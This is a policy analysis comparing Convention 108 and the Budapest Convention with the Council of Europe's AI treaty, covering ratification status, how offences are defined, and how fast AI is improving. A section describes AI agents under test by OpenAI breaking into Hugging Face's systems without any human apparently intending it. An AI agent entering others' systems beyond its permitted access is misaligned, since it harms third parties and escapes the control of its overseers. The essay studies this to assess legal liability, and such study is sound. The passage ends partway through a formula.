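# Where data-protection and cybercrime treaties fall short as models for AI governance

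## What do the two treaties do, and why are they models for AI?

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, is an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It works largely through treaties, which bind only the states that join them. Two of these treaties deal with computers. Convention 108, open for signature since 1981, covers the handling of personal data. The Budapest Convention, from 2001, covers computer crime and the collection of electronic evidence. Countries far from Europe have joined both, and people who want a global treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite them as models.

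A state normally joins a treaty in two steps. It signs to signal support and later ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. Ratification binds the state only once enough states have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. A state that missed the signing stage may be able to accede later, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. Much of the inaccurate information about the Council's AI treaty, its newest in this field, comes from confusing signing with ratifying.

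### Convention 108

Convention 108 was the first legally binding international instrument on data protection. It opened for signature on 28 January 1981 and has 55 parties on four continents, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention 108 and 108+*. The Council has 46 member states, so at least nine of the parties are non-members.

The treaty takes effect through national law. Each party enacts principles for processing personal data, including fairness, lawfulness and transparency, and gives people the right to see data about them, correct what is false and object to certain kinds of processing. Someone whose bank holds a wrong record relies on the national statute and complains to a national authority or court. The principles also help the bank, because an organisation that follows them knows it may lawfully process the data.

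Convention 108 also covers data transfers between countries. A country with strict privacy rules has a reason to block transfers to a country with none, since its citizens' data would lose protection there. If many countries did this, banks, airlines and employers could hardly operate internationally. Parties to the convention share the same basic rules and, in return, generally do not block transfers to one another on privacy grounds alone. A country that joins therefore gains easier data transfers with the other parties. The Council of Europe also presents membership as a way to win international recognition for a country's level of data protection.

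In 2018 the Council of Europe adopted a protocol to modernise Convention 108. A protocol is a further treaty that amends or adds to an existing one and needs its own ratifications. The modernised version, Convention 108+, is not yet in force. It strengthens the position of supervisory authorities, the independent national offices that oversee data processing. The 1981 text only required each party to name an authority to assist the other parties. An additional protocol of 2001 introduced the duty to set up an independent supervisor, and Convention 108+ brings that duty into the main text. The Council of Europe simplifies this history slightly when it credits the offices to Convention 108 in general.

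### The Budapest Convention

Suppose a thief in one country breaks into a hospital's server in another and stores the stolen files in a third. If the break-in is not a crime where the thief lives, the police there have no grounds for an arrest. The country where the files are stored may have no law that lets its police compel a hosting company to hand them over. Even if both laws exist, a formal request between governments can take months, and the company may delete its logs within days.

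Parties to the Budapest Convention agree to remove these obstacles. They criminalise a list of acts in their own law, including unauthorised access to a computer, interception of private communications, interference with data and computer fraud. Lawyers call this harmonisation, which means aligning national laws so that countries treat the same conduct alike. The parties also give their police powers suited to electronic evidence. For example, an officer can order a company to preserve data immediately, before anyone decides who may read it. The parties also help one another with investigations, and each keeps a contact point that answers requests around the clock.

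Unusually, a country that wants to join the Budapest Convention must pass or at least draft the relevant law before it is invited. The Council of Europe explains in *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols* that this law or draft must show that the country already applies the convention's provisions or is likely to do so. A minister then writes to the Secretary General, and the country receives an invitation if the current parties agree.

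The same Council of Europe list has 76 parties and 17 other states that have signed or been invited to join. Every Council of Europe member except Ireland is a party, so 31 of the 76 are non-members, including the United States, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and Tonga. China, India and Russia are not parties. Countries can also borrow from the treaty without joining, since the Council of Europe offers it to anyone as a "guideline, check list or model law", so its influence extends beyond the parties, though that influence is much harder to measure.

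Both treaties commit states to changing their own laws, and those national laws then apply day to day. The parties can invite any country to join, including those outside the Council of Europe. A committee of each treaty's parties meets regularly to discuss how the treaty applies to new problems. Neither treaty has inspectors or created an international agency to police the companies or criminals concerned.

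The number of parties to a treaty shows how far it has spread, but is weak evidence of how much crime or misuse of data it has prevented. The explanations for the spread also come largely from the Council of Europe, which has an interest in promoting its own treaties. Still, the lists of parties show that a regional organisation can write binding rules on a digital subject and persuade dozens of outside governments to accept them, which anyone drafting an AI treaty would like to repeat.

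### The appeal for AI

The two treaties are attractive models partly because they have lasted. Convention 108 is older than the web, the Budapest Convention is older than the iPhone, and governments still apply to join both. This offers some reassurance to readers who worry that AI moves too fast for treaties. The way the treaties grew is also attractive. A willing group of governments wrote each text without waiting for worldwide agreement, and others joined over the following decades as their own laws caught up.

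There is also an economic argument for common rules, similar to the one about data transfers. According to a legal commentary on LexBlog, no AI developer has an incentive to limit what its technology can do, because it fears that competitors will exploit whatever it leaves alone. The result may be worse for every developer and for society. With common rules, no country would have to fear that it alone was holding its companies back.

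The Council of Europe considered building directly on the two older treaties. In September 2019 its Committee of Ministers, where member governments take decisions, set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. CAHAI adopted its feasibility study on 17 December 2020. The study's published contents list shows a chapter on the Council's earlier work, with sections on personal data and cybercrime, and a later chapter on legal options. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework*, the options included a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, a modernisation of the Budapest Convention or Convention 108+, and a new binding instrument.

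CAHAI found that no international instrument dealt specifically with the challenges of AI, and that most documents addressing AI were non-binding recommendations. It wanted regulation to depend on risk, with support for uses of AI that strengthen human rights, extra rules for uses that pose significant or unknown dangers, and bans, or "red lines", where nothing less would be enough. Its members also argued that an international agreement on red lines could prevent complaints about competitive disadvantage.

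The study left open the option of amending the older treaties, although a new treaty followed. A summary of the study, *The Council of Europe's Feasibility Study on AI*, quotes CAHAI as expecting "a combination of binding and non-binding legal instruments", which could include a new treaty, an amended one, or both.

The study also considered what form a new treaty might take. An ordinary convention contains fairly concrete obligations and can give rights to people and companies. A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the detail to later protocols or national law. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, traces the choice back to CAHAI. She reports that CAHAI saw three advantages in the looser form: detailed duties might be premature, states would be readier to bind themselves, and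 rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

The first and third reasons rest on uncertainty about the technology, and the second concerns the number of parties. All three are reasons to depart from the Budapest Convention, which attracted its parties with a specific list of crimes and police powers. So the Council of Europe's AI treaty followed its predecessors more closely in open membership than in precision.

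### The AI Convention

A successor committee negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the AI Convention). The Council of Europe's 46 member states took part, along with the European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States. According to the Council's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024.

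Parties undertake to keep activities "within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems", from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In practice they must give effect to a set of principles:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability
- non-discrimination
- protection of personal data
- reliability
- management of risk.

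They must also prevent anyone from using AI systems to undermine democratic institutions. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, citing the Council's announcement, reports that the transparency duties include identifying AI-generated content. But the duties fall mainly on public authorities and companies acting for them, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). States have discretion over how to deal with other companies, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence.

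The soft wording of these duties makes them less demanding. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, by barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, cites the rule on telling people that they are dealing with a machine, under which parties must "seek to ensure" such notice "as appropriate for the context". The barristers also cite provisions on public consultation and digital literacy, and they judge that the language mostly encourages action and sets out few precise rights.

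Earlier drafts of the AI Convention were firmer. Stoyanova reviewed the four drafts that the negotiators published. The first two, from June 2022 and February 2023, called a person affected by an AI system an "AI subject" and gave that person the right to see the relevant records, to have a human review the decision, and to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The July 2023 draft dropped these formulations, and they did not return. Convention 108 sets out what people can demand from whoever holds their data, whereas what they can demand under the AI Convention depends much more on what each government chooses to enact.

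Stoyanova argues that the final duties can be just as robust despite being more abstract, because the parties must read them together with human rights law, which already binds many of them. This is a fair point about members of the Council of Europe, whose citizens can bring cases to the European Court of Human Rights. It is weaker for a party such as Japan or Canada, over which that court has no jurisdiction.

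Other readers accept the treaty's generality as necessary for a wide membership. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) had earlier called for a binding convention open to non-members. Its opinion on the draft attributed the "very general and abstract provisions" to the need to accommodate different legal and political traditions, and it expected further instruments on particular sectors to add detail. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell (2025) counts the flexible, technology-neutral design as a strength but thinks that the exemption of most private-sector activity will limit what the treaty achieves.

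A Conference of the Parties will interpret the convention and follow its implementation. Like the corresponding committees under the two older treaties, it cannot impose penalties. Parties from outside the Council of Europe must help pay for the monitoring, according to a Council of Europe note on joining. As under the older treaties, states that took no part in the drafting can join only by invitation after the treaty is in force, so China cannot sign today. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), a note in a University of North Carolina law journal, adds that the existing parties must consent unanimously.

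### Where ratification stands

The AI Convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. So far only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania signed a month later, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026).

The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* also lists 21 signatories, with the date of each signature. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other six are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. No EU country is listed separately. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states. The EU has ratified it but is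 not a member of the Council of Europe, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states.

In late September 2026, the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reported that the EU was still the only party to have ratified the convention. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. Even if four states had ratified in the last days of September, it could not have entered into force before 1 January 2027.

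Several web pages misreport the status of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), in an update dated August 2025, announced the treaty's entry into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway. The Dutch register shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and it does not list France. El Español's *La UE cambia las normas* (2026) reported that Spain had ratified, but Spain has not even signed in its own name. The EU's ratification seems a likely source of that mistake.

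Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls a treaty in this condition "expressive hard law". In Portfolio's account of his analysis, it is hard law because it is a binding treaty rather than a code of ethics, and it is expressive for now because the institutions that would give it effect have not started work. Governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting human rights in AI, and the text is broad enough that signing does not force them to change their own laws soon. Portfolio adds that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, still requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the object and purpose of what it signed.

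The same account gives two explanations for the delay. The first is that ordinary procedure takes time, as ministries consult, lawyers check existing statutes, and parliaments vote. The second is political. Once the Conference of the Parties exists, it can develop shared expectations about what the convention means, and governments that see AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security may not want those expectations to limit their choices.

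Jimoh's description fits a record of 21 signatures and one ratification, but slow procedure could also explain it. Convention 108 took more than four and a half years to enter into force, until October 1985, and the Budapest Convention took more than two and a half, until July 2004. At a little over two years, the AI Convention is not yet late by that standard. Countries that pass their own AI laws will provide a better test of the political explanation. The EU could move first because it already had its AI Act, a detailed regulation through which it has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies. If other signatories pass comparable laws and still do not ratify, procedure will no longer explain much of the delay.

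### A test for the comparison

A precedent transfers to AI when the conditions that made it work also hold for AI. The number of parties to an old treaty does not show whether a new one on another subject would work. Neither does the fact that AI is different from a database or a break-in, because every precedent differs from the new case in some way, and a difference matters only if it removes something the earlier treaty relied on.

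To apply this test, we identify the condition that made each feature of a treaty work, then check whether that condition holds for AI. One part of a treaty may transfer while another does not. For example, reciprocity in data transfers attracted countries because they wanted data to flow and could lose by staying outside. An AI treaty that closely copied the text of Convention 108 but offered members no comparable benefit could still fail to spread as widely.

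The Budapest Convention's entry procedure would be harder to adapt to AI. The existing parties judge whether an applicant's draft law covers what the convention covers. They can do this because the convention lists acts, and a lawyer can check whether the draft makes each one a crime. A similar procedure for AI would need a comparably precise list of harms that legislators in different countries would understand in the same way.

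## Can a treaty define AI harms as it defines crimes or data rules?

The Budapest Convention (officially the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, 2001) can work from a list of offences because its drafters built each one from elements that national lawyers already knew how to handle. In the simplest example, illegal access or hacking, Article 2 requires each party to make it a crime to access all or part of a computer system intentionally and "without right". A prosecutor therefore has to prove an act, a state of mind and a lack of permission.

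### The parts of an offence

The act is access, which the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the convention describes as entering any part of a system, including its hardware, stored data and directories. Sending someone an email does not count, even though the message reaches their machine. A computer system is any device that runs a program to process data automatically, so the 2001 definition covers phones and rented servers as well as desktops.

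The offence requires intention, so a technician who opens the wrong customer's server by mistake does not commit it. The drafters agreed to leave the exact meaning of "intentionally" to each country. This made the article easier to adopt, because criminal courts already have their own doctrines of intention, and a new international one would have clashed with many of them.

The same action on a computer can be legal or criminal depending on whether the person had permission. A security firm has permission to attack a bank's network if the bank hired it to do so. Visitors to a public website also have permission, since the owner consents to them by putting the site online. Courts routinely decide whether someone had permission by looking at contracts, employment and ownership.

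A legislator can therefore copy Article 2 into national law almost word for word. The article also gives governments some options, because many countries already punished hacking on different terms, and some objected to punishing an intrusion that did no damage or that revealed a weakness worth fixing. A party may limit the offence to intrusions that get past security measures, that are meant to obtain data or have some other dishonest aim, or that involve a computer connected to another computer.

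The resulting laws differ. Someone who deliberately enters an unprotected server commits a crime in a country that chose the broad version, but may not in one that requires a breach of security. Still, the laws are usually close enough for countries to help one another with extradition and evidence.

The United Nations adopted a cybercrime convention in 2024. Digital Watch's *Comparative analysis* finds that the UN convention largely replicates the Budapest Convention's definitions and defines illegal access in a similar way.

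A treaty can define some AI harms precisely, at least where governments already agree that the result is criminal, whatever technology produced it. The Budapest drafters agreed on child sexual abuse images. Article 9 extends to "realistic images" of a minor, which the Council of Europe explains can include pictures "generated entirely by the computer". Parties may opt out of that part, but where it applies, this rule from 2001 covers such images made with today's image generators. The drafters also considered making it a crime to distribute racist propaganda through computers, but some delegations objected on free-speech grounds, and the committee left the matter for a separate protocol.

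### Software with more than one use

Article 2 concerns what a person does with a computer. An AI treaty may also need to regulate a tool before anyone misuses it, and the Budapest Convention has one article that does this. Article 6 requires parties to criminalise producing, selling, importing or distributing a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, interception or interference with data or systems. It also covers trade in passwords and access codes, and possession of any of these items for criminal use. The drafters wanted the law to apply before a hacking offence took place, because they expected demand for hacking tools to create a black market.

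The drafters' main difficulty was dual-use software, which has both lawful and criminal uses. A program that tries thousands of passwords is useful to a thief and also to a company checking whether its staff have chosen weak ones. The Council of Europe reports that the drafters debated this at length. Prosecutors could rarely prove a case if the article covered only tools designed exclusively for crime, but guilt would depend on intent alone if it covered every tool. The drafters compromised by covering tools designed "primarily" for crime, which they expected to exclude most dual-use products. They also required proof that the accused intended the tool for one of the listed offences, and they exempted tools for authorised testing and protection.

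A general-purpose AI model, whose uses are not fixed when it is built, would hardly ever meet the wording of Article 6. A developer who trains a model to write code, summarise documents and answer questions has not designed it primarily for break-ins, even if it turns out to be very good at them. Evidence that many customers use the model for crime would not be enough to meet the article, which depends on how someone designed or adapted the tool. A developer who merely knows that some customers will misuse a model also lacks the specific intent that the article requires.

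The word "adapted" gives prosecutors a stronger basis for a case. If someone downloads a general-purpose model, trains it further on malicious code and sells the result as a hacking assistant, that version is plausibly "adapted primarily" for crime, and the seller's advertising may prove the intent. The same reasoning could apply to a program that directs an ordinary model at a list of targets. In both cases Article 6 covers the criminal product but not the underlying model. This limit is sensible for ordinary software, since few people would want to prosecute the developer of a network scanner. But a treaty on general-purpose AI with the same limit would not cover the general-purpose models themselves.

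Some governments would not accept even this limited rule. A party may decline to apply Article 6, except its ban on selling or distributing passwords and access codes. The convention's one rule about tools is therefore largely optional, which makes it a weak precedent for a treaty on AI, a tool with far more lawful uses.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. The incident is a useful test of the convention because the act was hacking, which the convention defines especially well.

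The act and the lack of permission are easy to establish. The agents entered someone else's computer system. OpenAI could authorise a test of its own systems, but only the owner of the other system, or someone else with rights over it, could authorise access to it.

Intention is much harder to establish. The agents chose the steps, but the convention provides for the liability of human beings and of legal persons such as companies, and a program is neither. The staff who set up the test are human, but running a test is different from intending a break-in at another company. If nobody at OpenAI ordered or wanted the intrusion, a prosecutor would have to argue that someone foresaw the risk and accepted it. Some legal systems treat that as a form of intention and others do not. Because the drafters left the question to national law, the same facts could be a crime in one country but not in another.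 A charge of aiding the offence would not help, since Article 11 also requires intent that the offence be committed.

OpenAI itself might be liable under Article 12, on corporate liability, but only through the conduct of a person. The Council of Europe sets out four conditions for the main form of this liability:

- someone committed an offence under the convention
- the offence was for the company's benefit
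- the offender held a leading position, such as director
- the offender acted on a power to represent the company, take decisions for it or exercise control within it.

Without an offence by a director or someone similar, the company is not liable in this way.

Under Article 12, a company can also be liable if a leading person's failure to supervise made an offence possible, which seems closer to what happened. However, the offender must still be a natural person acting under the company's authority and for its benefit. The explanatory report refers to employees and agents, but by "agents" it means people who act for the company. Article 12 could therefore apply if an engineer had deliberately sent the software into Hugging Face to improve OpenAI's test results, but not if the software went there without anyone intending it, however poor the supervision, because no human would have committed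 the underlying offence.

This gap has limits. If a criminal had used the same agents to break into Hugging Face, Article 2 would apply to the criminal as it would with any other tool. The convention also sets only a minimum, so a party may make companies liable without proof of anyone's intent. Hugging Face might also have a civil claim for negligence.

The power to make companies preserve logs could also be useful, because police who discover a break-in do not know at first whether a person ordered it. An order can last up to 90 days, and national law may allow police to renew it. But the convention does not oblige its parties to criminalise a break-in that no one intended. A country that did so alone might struggle to obtain extradition from a country with no matching offence.

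### A larger set of incidents

In *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, Marotta and Madnick (2025) of the MIT Sloan School of Management examined how well the UN convention covers AI incidents in general. They selected more than 70 incidents from 2023 to 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, sorted them into types and compared them with the convention's articles. They then gave each type one to three points on each of four criteria, for a maximum of 12: how common it was, how well the convention covered it, how many countries it affected and how complex its challenges were.

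| Type of incident | Share of sample | Treaty coverage | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake and synthetic media scams | 33% | Adequate | 10 |
| AI-generated impersonation and fraud | 18% | Adequate | 8 |
| Malicious use of AI tools | 11% | Moderate | 8 |
| Phishing and theft of credentials | 9% | Adequate | 6 |
| Misuse of facial recognition or surveillance | 9% | Moderate | 6 |
| Inappropriate or harmful AI outputs | 9% | Limited | 5 |
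| Child sexual abuse material and sextortion | 6% | Strong | 10 |

The remaining 5 per cent were too varied to score. Marotta and Madnick rate the treaty "highly effective" against deepfake scams and child sexual abuse material but find it needs significant improvement on harmful outputs.

The total scores are a poor measure of the treaty, because three of the four components describe the incidents. Deepfake scams score 10 partly because they are common and complicated, but neither trait makes the law against them better. The score for harmful outputs also contains a slip. Low prevalence is worth one point on the scale, but the paper awards two. With one point, the total would be 4, which matches the paper's verdict.

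The coverage ratings are more useful, although they depend on Marotta and Madnick's judgement. About two thirds of the incidents belong to types with adequate or strong coverage. Most of these involve a person using AI to commit a familiar crime, such as stealing money with a cloned voice. Coverage is weakest for harmful outputs, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm or giving false medical advice. It is only moderate for facial recognition, where examples include police arresting the wrong person after a false match. These harms can occur without anyone intending a crime.

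Marotta and Madnick go further and describe AI as an "autonomous actor" that undermines the traditional idea of criminal intent. They point out that the UN treaty's articles on illegal access and fraud assume a human offender, and they recommend an annex or official guidance on applying legal concepts such as intent to AI. The assumption is a problem, as the Hugging Face case shows. But the incidents in their sample mostly involve people using AI to deceive other people, so they are weak evidence that autonomous offending is already common. The sample also includes only incidents that someone reported and that Marotta and Madnick could verify, and they acknowledge that military and state surveillance are hard to document.

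The finding about intent also applies to the Budapest Convention, because the two treaties define illegal access so similarly. The coverage ratings apply less well. The UN treaty has an article on sharing intimate images without consent, which can apply to deepfakes, and the Budapest Convention has no such offence. The Budapest Convention's article on computer-related fraud is aimed at manipulating data processing. Using a cloned voice to persuade an employee to transfer money fits that description awkwardly, though a country's general fraud law may well cover it.

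### What else could a treaty define?

If intent is the obstacle, an AI treaty could instead regulate, for example, a list of uses, such as examining asylum claims. The EU's AI Act starts with such a list, and Stoyanova shows how exceptions complicate it. Under the Act, a system for asylum cases is generally not "high-risk" if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The Act assumes this for systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" or preparatory work. But sorting applications, which may be a narrow task in one office, may largely determine the result in another.

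A list of uses suits a system built for a single job. A general-purpose model has no particular use until someone gives it one, and that person may have little connection to the company that trained it. OpenAI's agents were being used in a security test, which a government would probably want to encourage.

The AI Convention instead defines its scope by effects, covering systems with "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". This avoids listing every technology and use, but it makes a violation hard to prove. If an official refuses asylum after reading an AI-generated summary, a court must determine how far the summary caused the refusal. Even a proven interference with a right may be lawful, since human rights law permits many interferences that have a legal basis and are necessary and proportionate.

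The drafts of the AI Convention reflect this difficulty. According to Stoyanova, the first draft assumed that any public-sector use of AI interferes with human rights, so each use needed a legal basis and a prior check that it was necessary and proportionate. The second draft narrowed this to systems "substantially informing" a decision, and the third dropped the provision. The December 2023 draft referred to violations of rights, adverse impacts on them, unlawful harm to them and systems "significantly affecting" them. Stoyanova sees this as a sign of confusion about what role human rights law should play.

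A treaty could also define capabilities, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. Such a definition suits general-purpose models better because it does not depend on the developer's intended use, and it could trigger precautions before a test like OpenAI's begins. But someone has to test whether a model has the capability, and the result depends on the testers' tools and effort, so two governments could agree on the wording and still disagree about whether a particular model meets it. The capability may also be valuable, since a model that can find a security flaw for an attacker can also find it for the network's owner.

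The amount of compute is easier to define. Compute is the calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a compute threshold is the amount above which a model falls under extra legal rules. A number means the same in every language, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But the amount of compute is a poor guide to harm. A threshold would exempt a small model adapted for fraud but cover a large one with good safeguards. It also becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with the same compute.

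Of these options, compute is the easiest to measure but the furthest from any injury, while effects on rights are close to the injury but hard to establish. The crime of illegal access largely avoids this trade-off, because the unauthorised entry is both the wrong the law is meant to prevent and the fact the prosecutor has to prove. An AI treaty could combine the options, for example by using compute to decide which models need testing and capabilities to decide which precautions follow. Those rules would be workable, but they would resemble product regulation more than the Budapest Convention.

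### Principles in place of definitions

According to Stoyanova, the first draft of the AI Convention had separate rules for significant and unacceptable levels of risk, and would have banned some of the unacceptable systems. The negotiators had removed these levels by the second draft. Outsiders cannot document why, because the talks were confidential. The final text has no levels of risk, and its general principles apply to every AI system within its scope.

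The principle of human dignity and individual autonomy shows how much this leaves open. The feasibility study had proposed that people should in principle be able to choose not to interact with an AI system, and to avoid AI-informed decisions that could significantly affect their lives. The explanatory report on the final treaty says more vaguely that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points" and that they should have control over how AI affects them, but it does not mention a right to refuse. One country could guarantee a human caseworker and another could decline to, and both could claim to respect the principle. Article 2 of the Budapest Convention also gives countries discretion, but it lists each permitted variation.

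The drafters expected human rights law to supply the missing detail. Stoyanova doubts that it can yet, noting in 2025 that the European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on any harm caused by an AI system. According to the explanatory report, the convention is not meant to create new human rights. Governments will therefore find little detail in the convention or human rights law about exactly what they must enact.

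The Parliamentary Assembly accompanied its remark about "very general and abstract provisions" with some criticism. The draft opinion in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) suggests that the negotiators could have written some principles, including privacy and non-discrimination, as individual rights. It also proposes that each party set up mechanisms to ban or restrict uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Ævarsdóttir, a member of the Assembly, took part in the plenary negotiations but could not attend the drafting sessions. She reports that some final compromises, particularly on the treaty's scope, reached the plenary too late for proper debate. Some of the vagueness may therefore result from how the treaty was negotiated, and a later protocol could still correct it.

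Defenders of the older treaties can rightly reply that Convention 108 also rests on open principles. "Fair" processing of personal data is no more precise than "reliable" AI, yet dozens of countries have turned the convention's principles into national laws that people use. A treaty can therefore be effective without a list of offences. The difficulty of defining AI harms counts mainly against the Budapest Convention as a model, and much less against Convention 108.

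Convention 108's principles are worded openly, but they have the advantage of applying to a defined object and a particular party. The object is personal data, which is information about an identifiable person, and the party is the controller, who decides why and how to use the data. A court may have to decide what is fair, but it usually knows which record is at issue and who is responsible for it.

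Where an AI system uses personal data, data-protection law can already apply. Marotta and Madnick cite a European regulator's fine against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, for collecting biometric data without authorisation. The regulator did not need to define AI harm or prove that anyone at Clearview had committed a crime. But a chatbot that gives false medical advice may cause serious injury without misusing any personal data, and the patient has no equivalent of a bank record to inspect and correct.

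An AI treaty could more easily reproduce the identifiable controller. The first two drafts of the AI Convention used the terms "AI provider" and "AI user", which covered public and private actors alike. The negotiators removed these terms in July 2023, and the final treaty addresses governments instead. The earlier drafts show that the negotiators could define these roles, so removing them was a choice about whom to bind. General-purpose AI makes the roles harder to assign when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, but a treaty could give each company separate duties. A duty on whoever tests an AI agent to keep it out of other people's computers would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, without requiring proof that a human intended the break-in.

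## Can treaty text keep up with AI?

After the break-in at Hugging Face, it is easy to propose a rule that companies must keep AI agents from entering other people's computers during testing. Such a rule would have seemed a strange priority to the negotiators of the AI Convention, whose first draft dates from June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology and people depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Hoxtell treats the dilemma as another name for the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change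 faster than the law. The two differ slightly, because even a very fast legislature would have to choose between acting before it knows the effects and acting after the technology has become hard to change.

A treaty adds a further difficulty because governments that guessed wrong must agree again to correct the mistake. Villalobos and Maas warn in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a single detailed treaty could fix the international rules on AI for decades. Collingridge advised keeping technologies and decisions flexible so that people could learn from mistakes while they were still easy to correct. For a treaty, that means either a quick way to change the text or a text that rarely needs changing.

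### How long changes have taken

The two older treaties do not offer a quick way to change the text.

| Treaty or protocol | Opened for signature | Result | Time from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | January 1981 | In force October 1985 | 4 years 8 months |
| Budapest Convention | November 2001 | In force July 2004 | 2 years 7 months |
| Protocol creating Convention 108+ | October 2018 | 34 of 38 necessary ratifications by May 2026 | 8 years so far |
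| Second protocol to the Budapest Convention | May 2022 | 4 of 5 necessary ratifications | 4 years 5 months so far |

The table understates the delay, because each count starts when the text was ready to sign. By 2010, according to *The Modernized Convention 108*, there was general agreement that new technologies and global digital services had made the 1981 treaty outdated. Negotiators finished the modernising protocol in May 2018. Eight states had ratified it by October 2020, and the Council of Europe counted 31 ratifications by September 2024. Progress then slowed, and Moldova's ratification on 15 May 2026 was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). At the pace of the last 20 months, the four ratifications still needed would take until 2028.

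The second protocol to the Budapest Convention covers electronic evidence held in another country, in several countries or in an unknown place. It lets police ask a service provider abroad directly for a subscriber's details, and it provides for faster help in emergencies and joint investigations. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* records 22 signatures on the first day and 52 to date. Only four of those states have ratified it, most recently Costa Rica in April 2026, and Global Security Mag (2022) reports that five must do so before it takes effect. The AI Convention also needs five ratifications, so a long list of signatures is a poor guide to when it will take effect.

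### What kept the old texts usable

Countries still join the Budapest Convention in its 2001 form. Papua New Guinea acceded on 6 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Hoxtell, drawing on Hanne Juncher, the Council's own Director for Human Rights, credits the convention's long life to a structure of rights and principles that does not depend on specific technologies. The point about technology is more convincing than the one about rights and principles, because the core of the convention is a list of offences. These have lasted because they describe what a person does to a computer system without specifying the kind of system or the method of attack.

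Convention 108 fits the explanation better. Sarajevo Times' *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs modernized Convention 108+* describes the convention's approach as technologically neutral and its core principles as having "stood the test of time". The right to correct a false record is as useful for records in a cloud database as it was for records on magnetic tape.

Neutral wording still leaves questions about how an old article applies to a new kind of crime. The committee of the parties to the Budapest Convention answers some of them in guidance notes, which the Council of Europe publishes and no parliament has to ratify. A 2022 note, for example, deals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The convention does not mention ransomware, but the note matches the parts of an attack to existing offences. Entering the victim's network is illegal access, encrypting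 the files is data interference, and seriously disrupting a hospital's computers in this way is system interference. The note does not bind courts, but it gives prosecutors in different countries a shared reading of the text.

A guidance note can apply an existing duty to a new case but cannot create a duty or power that the treaty lacks. The committee could not have used a note to let police demand data directly from a company abroad, so the parties needed a protocol. Convention 108 had the same limit. Its modernisation added duties to report data breaches and assess the impact of data processing, as well as new rights for people over automated decisions. Technology-neutral language in the 1981 text could not provide safeguards that its drafters had not thought of.

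A committee could do more with guidance under the AI Convention, because the duties are so general. It could reasonably read the duty to manage risk as requiring governments to make their own agencies test AI agents in isolation. But it could not require the same for private companies such as OpenAI, because the treaty leaves that to each government's discretion.

### Two years of AI progress

Fast growth in computing did not in itself make the old treaties obsolete. Chipmakers long doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a rate that would have multiplied it by about 5,800 in the 25 years since the Budapest Convention opened for signature. But breaking into a computer is the same offence however fast the machine is. AI's rapid progress is a problem only for rules whose effect depends on what AI can do.

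One measure of how fast AI is improving is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a recent doubling time of roughly four months, while METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

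To see what these rates mean for a treaty, we can apply them to the 24 months after the AI Convention opened for signature in September 2024:

growth = 2^(time elapsed ÷ doubling time)

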